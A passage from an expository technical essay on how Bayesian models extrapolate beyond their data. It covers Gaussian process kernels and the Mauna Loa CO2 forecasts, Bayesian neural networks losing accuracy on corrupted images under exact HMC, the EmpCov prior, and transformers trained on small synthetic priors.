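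mean = 2 k(x\*,1)/k(1,1) and variance = k(x\*,x\*) − k(x\*,1)²/k(1,1).

The squared-exponential kernel, a common default, is k(x,x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2) when its length scale and variance are both one. The length scale is roughly the distance over which the function can change much. The linear kernel, k(x,x′) = xx′, describes straight lines through the origin with a standard normal prior on the slope.

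| Query | Squared-exponential mean | Squared-exponential variance | Linear mean | Linear variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x = 2 | 1.21 | 0.63 | 4 | 0 |
| x = 3 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 6 | 0 |
| x = 4 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 8 | 0 |

At x = 3, the squared-exponential kernel gives a correlation of only 0.135 with the observed value, so the exact posterior has mean 0.27 and almost the same variance as before the observation. Under the linear kernel, the one observation fixes the slope at 2, so the exact posterior has mean 6 and zero variance.

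Both priors give the value at x = 1 a standard normal distribution, so observing it doesn't change the odds between the kernels, just as the odds between seed strains A and B don't change in cool soil. An observation at x = 2 would help, because given the first observation, the linear prior allows only the value 4 there.

Small changes to the prior also matter. If the lines can have a nonzero intercept, with its own standard normal prior, the kernel becomes 1 + xx′. The prediction at x = 3 is then 4, with a variance of 2.

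### Why the forecast returns to the prior mean

We can also write the posterior mean as a sum over the training points,

mean = Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ,x\*), where α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y.

The coefficients αᵢ are the same for every query, so if the kernel fades with distance, every term shrinks to zero as the query moves away from the data, and so does the mean. With a mean function m(x), the same formula applies to the differences between the observations and m, and the forecast returns to m(x\*). The reduction in variance also disappears, so far enough away the posterior is the prior, however much data the learner has.

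How quickly predictions return to zero depends on the kernel. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) suggests a kernel from the Matérn family, which includes exp(−|x − x′|), because it fades more slowly than the squared exponential. In the example, this kernel and the squared exponential both predict 0.27 at x = 3, but at x = 5 this kernel predicts 0.04 and the squared exponential predicts 0.0007. Predictions still return to zero, so the work also suggests a polynomial mean function, which lets forecasts grow with x.

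*Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports the same behaviour on nuclear data. Its models fitted the training measurements almost exactly, but a model with a constant mean function was already returning to that constant in the extrapolation region. In that region, the choice of mean function mattered more than the choice of kernel.

The length scale determines what distance from the data counts as far. Modellers usually estimate it from the data by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that the prior gives to the observed outputs after averaging over all functions. Rasmussen and Williams illustrate this with points generated using a length scale of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With the length scale set to 0.3, the best fit had almost no noise and a rapidly changing curve, and its uncertainty grew quickly away from the points.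 With a length scale of 3, the best fit was a slowly changing curve with a noise level of 0.89. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the original settings, but modellers can use it to compare only the kernels they try.

### The carbon dioxide record

The observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii has measured atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1958. The monthly averages rise from year to year and fall each summer as northern plants take up carbon. Rasmussen and Williams modelled the series with a sum of four kernels, whose settings appear in the scikit-learn tutorial *Gaussian process regression (GPR) on Mauna Loa CO2 data*. The last column below follows from those settings.

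| Part of the kernel | Typical size (parts per million) | Length scale | Correlation between values 25 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth trend | 66 | 67 years | 0.93 |
| Yearly cycle | 2.4 | 90 years, for changes in the cycle's shape | 0.96 |
| Medium-term irregularities | 0.66 | 1.2 years | 0.01 |
| Correlated noise | 0.18 | 7 weeks | 0 |

The long-range forecast depends mainly on the trend and the yearly cycle, because their correlations last for decades. The irregularities help fit the record but have almost no influence on a forecast 25 years ahead. The trend's correlation falls to about 0.01 after 200 years, so even with this kernel the forecast eventually returns to the prior mean.

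Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, fitted several standard kernels one at a time, without a combination of this kind, to the first 200 months and forecast the next 301. All the fits were nearly identical and matched the data closely in the training months. In the test months, the mean squared error was 1,200 for the squared-exponential, Matérn and periodic kernels and 980 for the rational quadratic, which mixes several length scales. Typical errors were therefore 31 to 35 parts per million, about as large as those from using the training average as the forecast for every month.

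Their own "spectral mixture" kernel had a mean squared error of 9.5, or a typical error of about 3 parts per million. Its 95% range contained the measurements for the whole 25 years. For two inputs a distance τ apart, this kernel is

k(τ) = Σ w exp(−2π²τ²v) cos(2πτμ).

Each term describes a wave with period 1/μ, whose correlation fades over a distance of about 1/√v. Maximising the marginal likelihood sets the weights w, frequencies μ and widths v. On the carbon dioxide data, the fit included a component with a 12-month period and a very small v, so the yearly cycle continued far into the forecast. On airline passenger numbers, a very low-frequency component modelled the upward trend. The mean squared error over 48 test months was 460, compared with 4,200 for the best standard kernel and at least 37,000 for the others.

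Points in a gap between training data can also be far from the data. In another test, Wilson and Adams removed the central part of a symmetrical wave pattern, leaving a gap nine units wide. The standard kernels predicted reasonably within half a unit of the remaining points but missed the pattern in the rest of the gap. The spectral mixture kernel reconstructed the pattern almost perfectly.

These comparisons use single standard kernels, not the four-part kernel that Rasmussen and Williams built by hand. But Wilson and Adams point out that a person had to look at the curve to design that kernel, and that the curve included the years they used for testing. Their method finds the periods automatically, but still assumes that correlations depend only on the distance between inputs.

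Rasmussen (2024), in *Mauna Loa Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Model*, has since replaced the trend kernel. The newer prior has a mean of 280 parts per million, the pre-industrial level, plus random walks that start in 1750. Beyond the last measurement, the random-walk kernels are constant or quadratic in time rather than fading with distance, so the forecast continues the recent curve instead of falling back to 280, and its uncertainty keeps growing. In July 2025, Rasmussen's *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Growth Rate* forecast that the concentration would reach 450 parts per million by October 2033, give or take 17 months.

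Another option is to learn the prior from earlier examples. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) estimates the mean function and the covariances directly from a collection of past series. On atmospheric climate data, the learned prior's root-mean-square error was 21% lower than that of a kernel designed by Rasmussen. The learned prior converges to the best Gaussian approximation of the process behind the past series, so its forecasts depend on the new series coming from the same process.

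### How people continue a curve

People also have to make assumptions when they extend a curve beyond the data. Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues compared people's extrapolations with the predictions of two flexible priors in *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (2016). One, a compositional prior, built its kernels by adding and multiplying up to three simple ones (linear, periodic and squared exponential). The other, Wilson and Adams's spectral mixture, can approximate the same patterns but doesn't build them from separate parts such as a line and a cycle.

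In one experiment, 52 participants saw 20 curves drawn from the compositional prior and chose the best continuation of each. They chose the compositional prediction 69% of the time, the spectral mixture 17% and a plain squared exponential 14%. Because the curves came from the compositional prior, participants may simply have recognised the right answer, so the researchers drew 20 new curves from a spectral mixture and asked 65 other people to choose between the compositional and spectral mixture predictions. They still chose the compositional prediction 68% of the time.

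The second result is evidence about people's assumptions, not their accuracy. A learner that knew the true spectral-mixture kernel would have the lowest expected error on those curves, so a preference for lines and cycles was probably a disadvantage. Participants shown unlabelled carbon dioxide and airline data favoured combinations similar to those that earlier statistical analyses had found.

In a further experiment, 36 people drew the missing parts of curves themselves. Between observed points, their drawings were about equally close to the squared-exponential and compositional predictions, with average distances of 56 and 58 units respectively. Beyond the data, they were closer to the compositional prediction, at 84 units compared with 98 for the squared exponential. The spectral mixture was the furthest from people's drawings in both regions. However, all the curves came from the compositional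 prior, which may have favoured it.

*The Human Kernel* (2015) estimated kernels from people's extrapolations. These kernels inspired new ones for extrapolation problems.

### A step function and a curve that is too smooth

In the examples so far, the forecast was poor because the data were too far away. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Müller and colleagues show a Gaussian process whose predictions get worse as data accumulate around the query. The true function is a step. The prior has a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.4 and a variance of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 10 evenly spaced points, most of the step lies within the 95% range. As the number of points rises to 400, the range narrows around a curve that is too smooth.

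The variance formula explains the narrowing. It does not include the outputs, so the poor fit at the jump does not widen the range. Once the points are close together compared with the length scale, forty times as many points make the range five or six times narrower.

The curve sharpens much more slowly. A squared-exponential prior gives a wave of frequency s a variance proportional to exp(−2π²ℓ²s²), where ℓ is the length scale, so rapid changes are extremely improbable under it. The posterior mean reproduces a wave only if this prior variance is larger than the noise that remains after averaging. If the points span an interval of length one and we ignore the ends, the highest such frequency is roughly 1.5 cycles per unit with 10 points and 1.8 with 400. The smoothed jump becomes only about a fifth narrower. Immediately beside the jump, the error remains close to half the jump's height,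 which is five or six times as many standard deviations with 400 points as with 10.

Müller and colleagues present this as another case of the posterior concentrating on a wrong answer, as they found with the coins. Every function drawn from a squared-exponential prior is infinitely smooth, so none of them is a step function. But the comparison is inexact, because smooth functions can approximate a step as closely as we like outside a small region around the jump. This learner therefore keeps improving, whereas the coin learner settles on 0.6. Near the jump, however, its uncertainty shrinks far faster than its error.

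Estimating the length scale from the data doesn't guarantee reliable uncertainty ranges. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, studied a slightly modified squared-exponential kernel with the scale chosen to maximise the marginal likelihood. They proved that the resulting ranges are misleadingly narrow for a large class of functions. Widening the ranges by a logarithmic factor, or adding a logarithmic term to the estimate of the scale, makes them reliable under some further restrictions.

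### Honest and confident failure

A forecast with a poor mean can still be useful if its stated uncertainty covers the error, but it is misleading if the truth lies far outside the stated range. When a Gaussian process returns to its prior mean far from the data, either can happen, depending on the prior variance.

Suppose that in the two-kernel example the true value at x = 3 is 6, as the linear kernel predicts. The squared-exponential mean is 0.27 whatever the prior variance, because the prior variance cancels out of the formula for the mean when there is no noise. The uncertainty around that mean does depend on the prior variance.

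| Prior variance | Standard deviation at x = 3 | Error in standard deviations | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 5.8 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 36 | 5.94 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The prediction fails with either variance, but its stated uncertainty is large enough to reflect the error when the variance is 36 and too small when it is 1. Maximising the marginal likelihood of the single observation would give a variance of 4, which is still too small. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* warns about this case, in which the training data don't represent the function's scale elsewhere.

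Kernels whose correlations never fade carry a different risk, because their predictions can be overconfident far from the data. The linear kernel predicts the value at x = 3 with zero variance, so its log loss is infinite if the prediction is wrong. An exactly periodic kernel would similarly rule out any change in a seasonal cycle. Rasmussen and Williams avoided this by letting the carbon dioxide cycle drift over a length scale of 90 years, and the intercept in the earlier example also adds some uncertainty. These changes account only for the kinds of error the modeller has allowed for.

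For economic applications, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* recommends refusing to predict for any query outside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training inputs. This rule would exclude the queries at x = 3 and in later decades of the carbon dioxide record, but not those at the step or in the gap in Wilson and Adams's wave pattern, which are inside the hull.

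## Bayesian neural networks on corrupted images

A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights, usually an independent normal distribution with mean zero for each one, whereas a Gaussian process has a prior over functions. The network's latent is the full list of weights, which may contain millions of numbers.

The posterior predictive averages over all possible networks, while ordinary training searches for the single setting of the weights with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Under a zero-mean normal prior, this means minimising the usual training loss plus a penalty on large weights. Researchers can see the effect of averaging by comparing the MAP estimate with the Bayesian average, using the same data, architecture and type of prior for both.

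### Sampling from the posterior

Nobody can average over all possible networks, so researchers average over a sample of them. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws the sample by treating the current weights as the position of a particle. It gives the particle a random push and simulates its motion over a landscape defined by the posterior density. The particle's final position is a candidate for the next network in the sample, and an accept-or-reject step corrects for errors in the simulation. In the long run, the particle visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. Methods that need less compute lack this guarantee because they assume a simple shape for the posterior or estimate the density from small batches of data.

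In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on 512 specialised chips. They used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, and 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample took about an hour and more than 70,000 simulation steps, each using the whole training set. Three independent runs produced 720 networks and used as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

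No finite run can prove that the sampler has reached every important region of the posterior. But for 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images, pooling the three runs gave hardly more variation than a single run. Some weights had different distributions in different runs, but this matters less because different weights can produce the same predictions.

### From the best method to one of the worst

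The researchers tested the networks on clean images and on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions such as noise, blur and fog at five intensities. They compared HMC with a single ordinary network, an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks trained separately, and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that uses small batches and needs less computation.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Average accuracy on corrupted images |
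|---|---|---|
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |

HMC had the highest accuracy of the four on clean images and the lowest on corrupted ones. On most measures, the more elaborate samplers in the study matched HMC's predictions more closely than SGLD did, and they were less accurate than SGLD on corrupted images. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that doing well on corrupted data may be a sign that a Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

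Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause in a follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They highlight the strongest level of pixelation, at which people can still recognise the objects. The Bayesian average classified 44% of these images correctly and the MAP estimate 69%, although the Bayesian average had been more than five percentage points ahead on clean images. Pixelation is an unusually bad case. Across all corruptions, the two methods were about equally accurate, so corruption typically eliminated the Bayesian average's lead.

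The follow-up also tested smaller networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. These results are for a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, in which every neuron in the first layer receives every pixel.

| Test images | MAP estimate | HMC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Change of scale | 77.6% | 69.5% |
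| Brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 63.3% |

A convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, had similar problems. With a Laplace prior, which allows more large weights than a normal prior, it classified brightened or foggy digits no better than random guessing. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy on the same images.

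Two further experiments took their test images from a different dataset. In the first, networks trained on MNIST classified digits in photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), cropped and converted to greyscale. The Bayesian convolutional networks were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than the MAP estimate, but all methods did about equally well with fully connected networks. In the second, networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs from STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The Bayesian average did better than the MAP estimate but much worse than the ensemble.

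### Weights that the data never constrain

MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so some pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every training image. In a fully connected network, the weights attached to these pixels are multiplied by zero throughout training, so they have no effect on the predictions.

Lemma 1 of the follow-up paper states the consequence. Suppose an input is zero in every training example, and the prior on one of its first-layer weights, w, is independent of the prior on all the other weights, W′. Then the posterior for w is the same as its prior. The proof uses the fact that the likelihood doesn't contain w:

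p(w, W′|D) ∝ p(D|W′) p(W′) × p(w).

The data change only the part that involves W′. For the same reason, the cool-soil seeds in the first section left the odds between strains A and B unchanged.

The MAP estimate maximises the same product, so it sets w to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for the usual normal prior. If noise lights the pixel at test time, the MAP network multiplies the noise by zero, while each network in the Bayesian average multiplies it by its own random weight.

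In most networks, these random contributions don't cancel out in the average, even though they are negative as often as positive, because each neuron's total passes through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. They would cancel in a linear model. Suppose a neuron receives a total of 1 from the rest of the image, plus wc from a border pixel with value c, where the weight w has a standard normal posterior because the data never constrained it.

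| Border pixel value c | MAP output | Average output, no ReLU | Average output, with ReLU | Share of networks in which the neuron outputs zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 16% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.76 | 37% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 4.51 | 46% |

As the pixel gets brighter, the average output rises and more of the networks lose the neuron's signal entirely. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that if the pixel is bright enough, a sampled network's predicted class typically depends on its random weights and not on the rest of the image. Their proof assumes an upper limit on the other weights, which a normal prior does not impose.

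These results are consistent with the guarantee that exact Bayesian prediction is best on average over the prior. If the true rule for labelling digits were a random draw from this prior, border pixels would matter as much as any others, and a network that ignored them would do worse on average. In reality, they carry almost no information about the digit, so setting their weights to zero is a good guess. But the MAP estimate would also ignore an informative pixel if it had been black throughout training.

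Ordinary training benefits from this even without the penalty on large weights, because the unused weights then stay at their initial values, which are usually small. In tests without the penalty, larger initial weights made the trained networks less robust to most corruptions.

### Any combination of pixels that stays constant

Few inputs are zero in every example, but the same problem arises when some combination of inputs never varies. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in training. Their contribution to a neuron is

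w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂).

The last term is zero whenever x₁ = x₂, so data with equal pixels can determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. When noise makes the pixels unequal, the prediction also depends on that unknown difference.

Proposition 2 extends this to any linear dependence, meaning a fixed weighted sum of the inputs that has the same value in every training example. It assumes that the first layer's weights and biases have independent normal priors with mean zero and equal variance. The posterior for the corresponding combination of weights is then the same as its prior, and the MAP estimate sets that combination to zero. The proof treats the bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals one, then rotates the coordinates so that the constant combination becomes an input that is always zero. Rotation doesn't change a normal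 prior with mean zero and equal variances, so Lemma 1 applies to the new input.

For convolutional networks, the relevant dependences are those among the pixels within each small patch that a filter covers. Shifting an MNIST digit sideways hardly changes how its patches look, and the Bayesian convolutional network was very robust to such shifts. Gaussian noise adds variation in every direction and breaks all the dependences.

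To check the explanation, the researchers split the MNIST images into principal components, which are directions in the space of images ordered by how much the images vary along them. In directions with almost no variation, the sampled weights followed their prior distribution almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero. The researchers then added noise to the test images along some of these directions. The MAP estimate was very robust to noise along the 50 directions with the least variation, but the Bayesian average was not. Along the 50 directions with the most variation, the two methods were similarly robust.

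The explanation also predicts that the Bayesian average will do poorly when there is very little training data, because more combinations of pixels will then be constant by chance. With 50 training digits, the MAP estimate was right on 66.4% of ordinary test images and the Bayesian average on 53.4%. With 1,000 digits, both were right on about 90%.

This failure is the opposite of the one in the two-coin example, where the prior left out the truth and the posterior became nearly certain of a wrong coin. The prior over networks includes some that handle the corrupted images fairly well, since the MAP estimate is one of them, but the posterior remains too spread out. More training images of the same kind would not help, because their border pixels would be black too.

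### Why cheaper approximations escape

An ensemble averages several approximate MAP estimates. Each member has weights near zero in the unconstrained directions, so the average does too. Two other popular methods also stay close to ordinary training. SWAG fits a normal distribution to the weights that the optimiser passes through late in training, when the penalty has already shrunk the unused combinations. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and randomly switches off parts of it when making predictions.

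Mean-field variational inference avoids the problem for a different reason. It approximates the posterior with an independent normal distribution for each weight. In the example of two equal pixels, the true posterior has a narrow range for w₁ + w₂ and a wide one for w₁ − w₂. If the weights are independent, their sum and difference must have the same variance, so an approximation that fits the sum well makes the difference too certain. This error happens to protect the network on corrupted images. On MNIST, the method's accuracy was 62.5% under Gaussian noise, between the MAP estimate and HMC, and 68.9% on brightened images, better than both. The method does not help with a pixel that is always black, because it can represent that posterior correctly. A normal approximation that allowed correlations between weights would not help in either case.

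Models that are linear in their parameters mostly avoid the problem even with exact inference. In linear regression with a normal prior and normal noise, the posterior mean of the weights is also the MAP estimate, so exact Bayesian inference and MAP estimation make the same central prediction. Suppose a test input differs from the training inputs by a vector v, in a direction along which the training inputs never varied. Its prediction changes by wᵀv, which has mean zero and variance α²|v|² if each weight has prior variance α². The predictive uncertainty grows, but the central prediction does not change. The same holds for Gaussian process regression.

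The Bayesian networks' uncertainty was less reliable. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the small Bayesian networks had a better average log loss than the MAP estimate, but they did much worse than the ensembles when the corruption was severe. For ResNet-20 at the highest corruption intensity, the Bayesian average had a slightly worse log loss than even the MAP estimate.

### A prior based on the training images

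If the unconstrained weights keep their prior, one remedy is to give them a better one. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose the EmpCov prior (short for empirical covariance) for the weights in the first layer:

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. The prior variance is large along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and only ε along directions in which they never vary. Every sampled network therefore has weights near zero along the directions without variation, much like the MAP estimate. For convolutional networks, Σ is the covariance of image patches instead. The prior depends on the training images but not on their labels.

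This prior made the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 much more robust. Both became competitive with ensembles, and the gains were largest for noise and for the new image collections. Changing the shape of the prior without regard to direction did not solve the problem. Networks with Laplace, Student-t and other priors all did badly on MNIST images with Gaussian noise, brightness or fog.

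Even with the EmpCov prior, the Bayesian average was less accurate than the MAP estimate on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the prior raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, but had little effect under brightness or fog. Those two corruptions raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of the filter's weights, which can push a whole layer of ReLU neurons to zero. A second prior, which favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero, largely fixed the problem for brightness and fog but did not help with Gaussian noise.

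In another test, the training images had ten extra pixels that perfectly predicted the digit, and the test images did not. The EmpCov prior, which allows large weights on such pixels because they vary so much in training, lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%. The prior assumes that directions that vary little in training are unimportant and that those that vary a lot may matter, but the training images cannot show whether this holds for the test images.

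### Is the normal prior to blame?

Some researchers already suspected the usual normal prior on weights. Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single ordinary network even on ordinary test data. Predictions improved when they used a "cold" posterior,

posterior ∝ (likelihood × prior)^(1/T), with T below one.

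This concentrates the posterior on the best-fitting networks, whereas the tempered posteriors in the section on coins reduced the data's influence. One hypothesis Wenzel and colleagues proposed was that normal priors on weights are inadequate.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues disagreed. In their experiments, the ordinary posterior beat both single networks and ensembles on clean images, and on film reviews T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures they tried. They traced most of the earlier result to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. The likelihood does not properly count the extra evidence from these copies, so some cooling may be a reasonable correction. They also found that normal, logistic and mixture priors gave accuracies within one percentage point of each other on the film reviews, and concluded that the network's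 architecture matters more than the prior on its weights.

Later work found more than one cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the benefit of cooling with augmentation alone, with the prior alone, and with curation alone, which means keeping only clearly labelled images when building a dataset. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) observes that it has been hard to say exactly which experiments will show the effect. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that cooling helps only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data too loosely. A poor prior can cause this, as can other features of the model.

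Most of this debate concerns test images that resemble the training images. On corrupted images, cooling also matters because it directly shrinks the weights that the training data don't constrain. The posterior for these weights is the same as their prior, and raising a normal density with variance α² to the power 1/T gives a normal density with variance Tα². At T = 0.01, the random weights are a tenth as large. Applying the power to the likelihood alone, as some papers do, would leave them unchanged. In a small MNIST experiment by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, a temperature of 0.001 closed the gap with ordinary training under Gaussian noise. In the follow-up paper, however, cooling to 0.01 made the convolutional network on MNIST less accurate on brightened and striped digits, and did not significantly improve its average accuracy over all corruptions.

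The claim that normal priors are adequate therefore rests mainly on clean test data, which cannot show how a prior will behave on other data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, illustrate this with one network and two normal priors on its weights. The network fitted the same points well under both priors, but its uncertainty away from those points was very different. Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Pathologies in Priors and Inference for Bayesian Transformers*, also attribute part of the poor performance of their Bayesian transformers to weight priors. Better-chosen priors improved the results, though not enough to match ordinary training. However, they used only posterior approximations that take little compute, so some of the remaining gap may come from the approximate inference.

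### Is Bayesian averaging robust by nature?

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues call their result surprising, partly because many approximate Bayesian methods do well on corrupted images, and because methods that are more accurate on clean images are usually more accurate on shifted ones too. D'Angelo and Henning question the related expectation that exact Bayesian inference will at least be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs.

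If a learner considers only two functions, g and h, which differ everywhere, and the data come from g, it soon becomes certain of g at every input, including inputs far from any it has seen. The inference is exact and the predictions are correct, but the learner's uncertainty does not indicate whether an input is unfamiliar.

Neural networks can represent a much larger set of functions, so D'Angelo and Henning also studied infinitely wide networks, for which the exact posterior is a Gaussian process. With a squared-exponential kernel, uncertainty falls only near the data, so it works well for detecting unfamiliar inputs. This is not true of the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, whose prior variance differs between inputs and whose correlations depend on more than the distance between them. HMC on networks of ordinary width gave similar patterns of uncertainty, which suggests that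 the behaviour comes from the architecture, not the infinite width.

The researchers then used an infinitely wide ReLU network to tell two handwritten digits apart. Its prediction was much less certain for one test digit than for one picture of clothing. These are extreme examples, the digit with the least certain prediction and the item of clothing with the most certain one. In experiments by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, the Bayesian average gave a CIFAR-10 image higher confidence than a house-number photograph about 88% of the time, compared with 85% for an ensemble. But a specialised detection method separated the two kinds of image 99% of the time.

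D'Angelo and Henning argue that the goals of good predictions and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can conflict. On data with a repeating pattern, a periodic kernel had about half the squared error of a squared-exponential kernel on test points (0.014 compared with 0.029). Its predictions were also confident far outside the training range, because a periodic kernel implies that the pattern continues. A prior helps a learner extrapolate by ruling out alternatives, which also reduces the learner's uncertainty.

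On this view, there is no reason to expect averaging alone to make a network robust. The prior has to specify what the network should do where the data provide no information, and D'Angelo and Henning cite the priors of Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues as an example. The two papers are compatible. Lemma 1 shows that under exact inference the prior on unconstrained weights carries over directly to the predictions, and the EmpCov experiments show that changing the prior alone can recover much of the lost accuracy. The normal prior works well on clean images, but its fault is that it gives large random weights to directions that don't matter.

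### Priors that depend on the test input

Designing a prior for unseen inputs is hard. D'Angelo and Henning point out that methods for translating a desired behaviour into a prior on weights need a list or region of inputs in advance, and do not control the network's behaviour outside it. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, instead let the prior depend on the test input x\* as well as the training inputs.

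Their prior gives the weights w a density proportional to exp(E), where

E = Σ over outcomes y of [log p(y|x₁,w) + … + log p(y|x_N,w) + log p(y|x\*,w)].

For a yes-or-no outcome that the network predicts with probability p, each input contributes log p + log(1 − p). This is highest when p is one half and falls without limit as p approaches zero or one. The prior therefore favours weights that keep p near one half. If an input feature was constant in training but takes a different value in x\*, large weights on that feature become less probable, because they would make the prediction at x\* extreme. A test input similar to the training inputs hardly changes the prior.

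Slavutsky and Blei treat the query as evidence that the relationship learned in training may no longer hold, whereas in the usual Bayesian calculation the arrival of a query provides no information about the latent.

Slavutsky and Blei's method, VIDS, trains a second network to output an approximate posterior for each test input. Training this network requires examples of shifted inputs, which are usually unavailable, so VIDS draws many small random samples from the training set and treats each as a different environment. They report better accuracy, calibration and robustness than existing methods on simulated and real data.

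VIDS applies the new prior only to the final prediction layer, after ordinary training has fixed the rest of the network, so it does not directly correct the first-layer weights that caused poor generalisation on MNIST. It simulates new environments by resampling the training images, which changes how often each image appears but cannot brighten a pixel that is black in all of them.

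## Transformers trained on steps, sines and lines

The sampler in the image experiments starts again for every new dataset. A prior-data fitted network does most of the computation in advance, while it trains on artificial datasets. Given a new dataset and a query, it then outputs a prediction in a single pass.

A transformer's forecast beyond the training distribution can be poor because the exact posterior predicts badly, or because the network fails to match the posterior. Müller and colleagues (2024) separated these two sources of error by choosing priors small enough to compute the exact posterior predictive, then plotting it beside the network's forecasts.

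### A finite list of curves

Each prior is a finite list of curves, usually with equal probabilities. A program picks one curve, draws inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the curve's values. If f(x,l) is the value of curve l at x, the posterior weights are

p(l|D) ∝ exp(−Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ,l))² / 0.02).

Each curve's weight therefore depends on its own squared errors, not on how well it would combine with other curves. Missing a data point by 0.1 lowers a curve's log weight by 0.5 nats relative to a curve that passes exactly through the point, and missing it by 0.5 lowers it by 12.5 nats.

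The transformers had four or eight layers and trained on datasets of 1 to 100 examples. For each prior, the researchers tried several network sizes and training settings, with up to 400,000 training steps, and looked for the lowest final training loss. The order of the examples does not affect the network's output, which suits the problem because order carries no information when examples are independent.

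### Forecasts unlike any curve in the prior

The first prior contained only step functions, which are flat except for one upward jump. When the examples came from a sloping line, the network and the exact posterior both predicted a nearly smooth rise.

Averaging produces the smoothness. Suppose the data are two points, 0 at x = 0.2 and 0.3 at x = 0.8. The jump could be anywhere between them with roughly equal probability. At x = 0.5, half of the plausible steps have already jumped, so their average is 0.15. The average climbs in a straight line across the gap, even though every curve being averaged has a sudden jump.

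The second prior contained waves of the form 0.2 sin(3πx + φ), with 101 possible values of the shift φ. When the examples came from a wave with a different frequency, sin(2πx), the network predicted an almost flat line and again closely matched the exact posterior. No shift fits these examples well, so many shifts keep some weight, and the peaks of some waves cancel the troughs of others when averaged.

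This uncertainty would disappear with a little more data. If the unfamiliar wave also has a height of 0.2 and the examples are evenly spread, each example moves the log odds between the best and worst shifts by about 2 nats. The exact forecast would soon become a wave of the wrong frequency. Its squared error would be almost the same as the flat line's, but it would look far more definite.

The third prior was an equal mixture of such waves and straight lines with various slopes and heights, with no sloped waves. Given examples from a slightly sloped wave, both the network and the exact posterior predicted a sloped wave, because an average of a level wave and a sloping line has features of both. Longer training brought the network closer to the posterior, with diminishing returns.

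The exact posterior combines waves and lines this way only while both have some weight. Suppose the true curve is one of the prior's waves plus a slope that rises by m across the range. A wave that misses the slope has a mean squared error of m²/12, so it loses about 4.2m² nats per example. A line that matches the slope but misses the wave loses about 1 nat per example. For m = 0.2, the wave's advantage over the line grows by more than 0.8 nats per example, so after 20 examples the line's weight is negligible and the forecast again has no overall slope. Müller and colleagues confirm in their appendix that the exact forecast for a sloped wave gets worse as data accumulate.

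### An earlier result that seemed to rule this out

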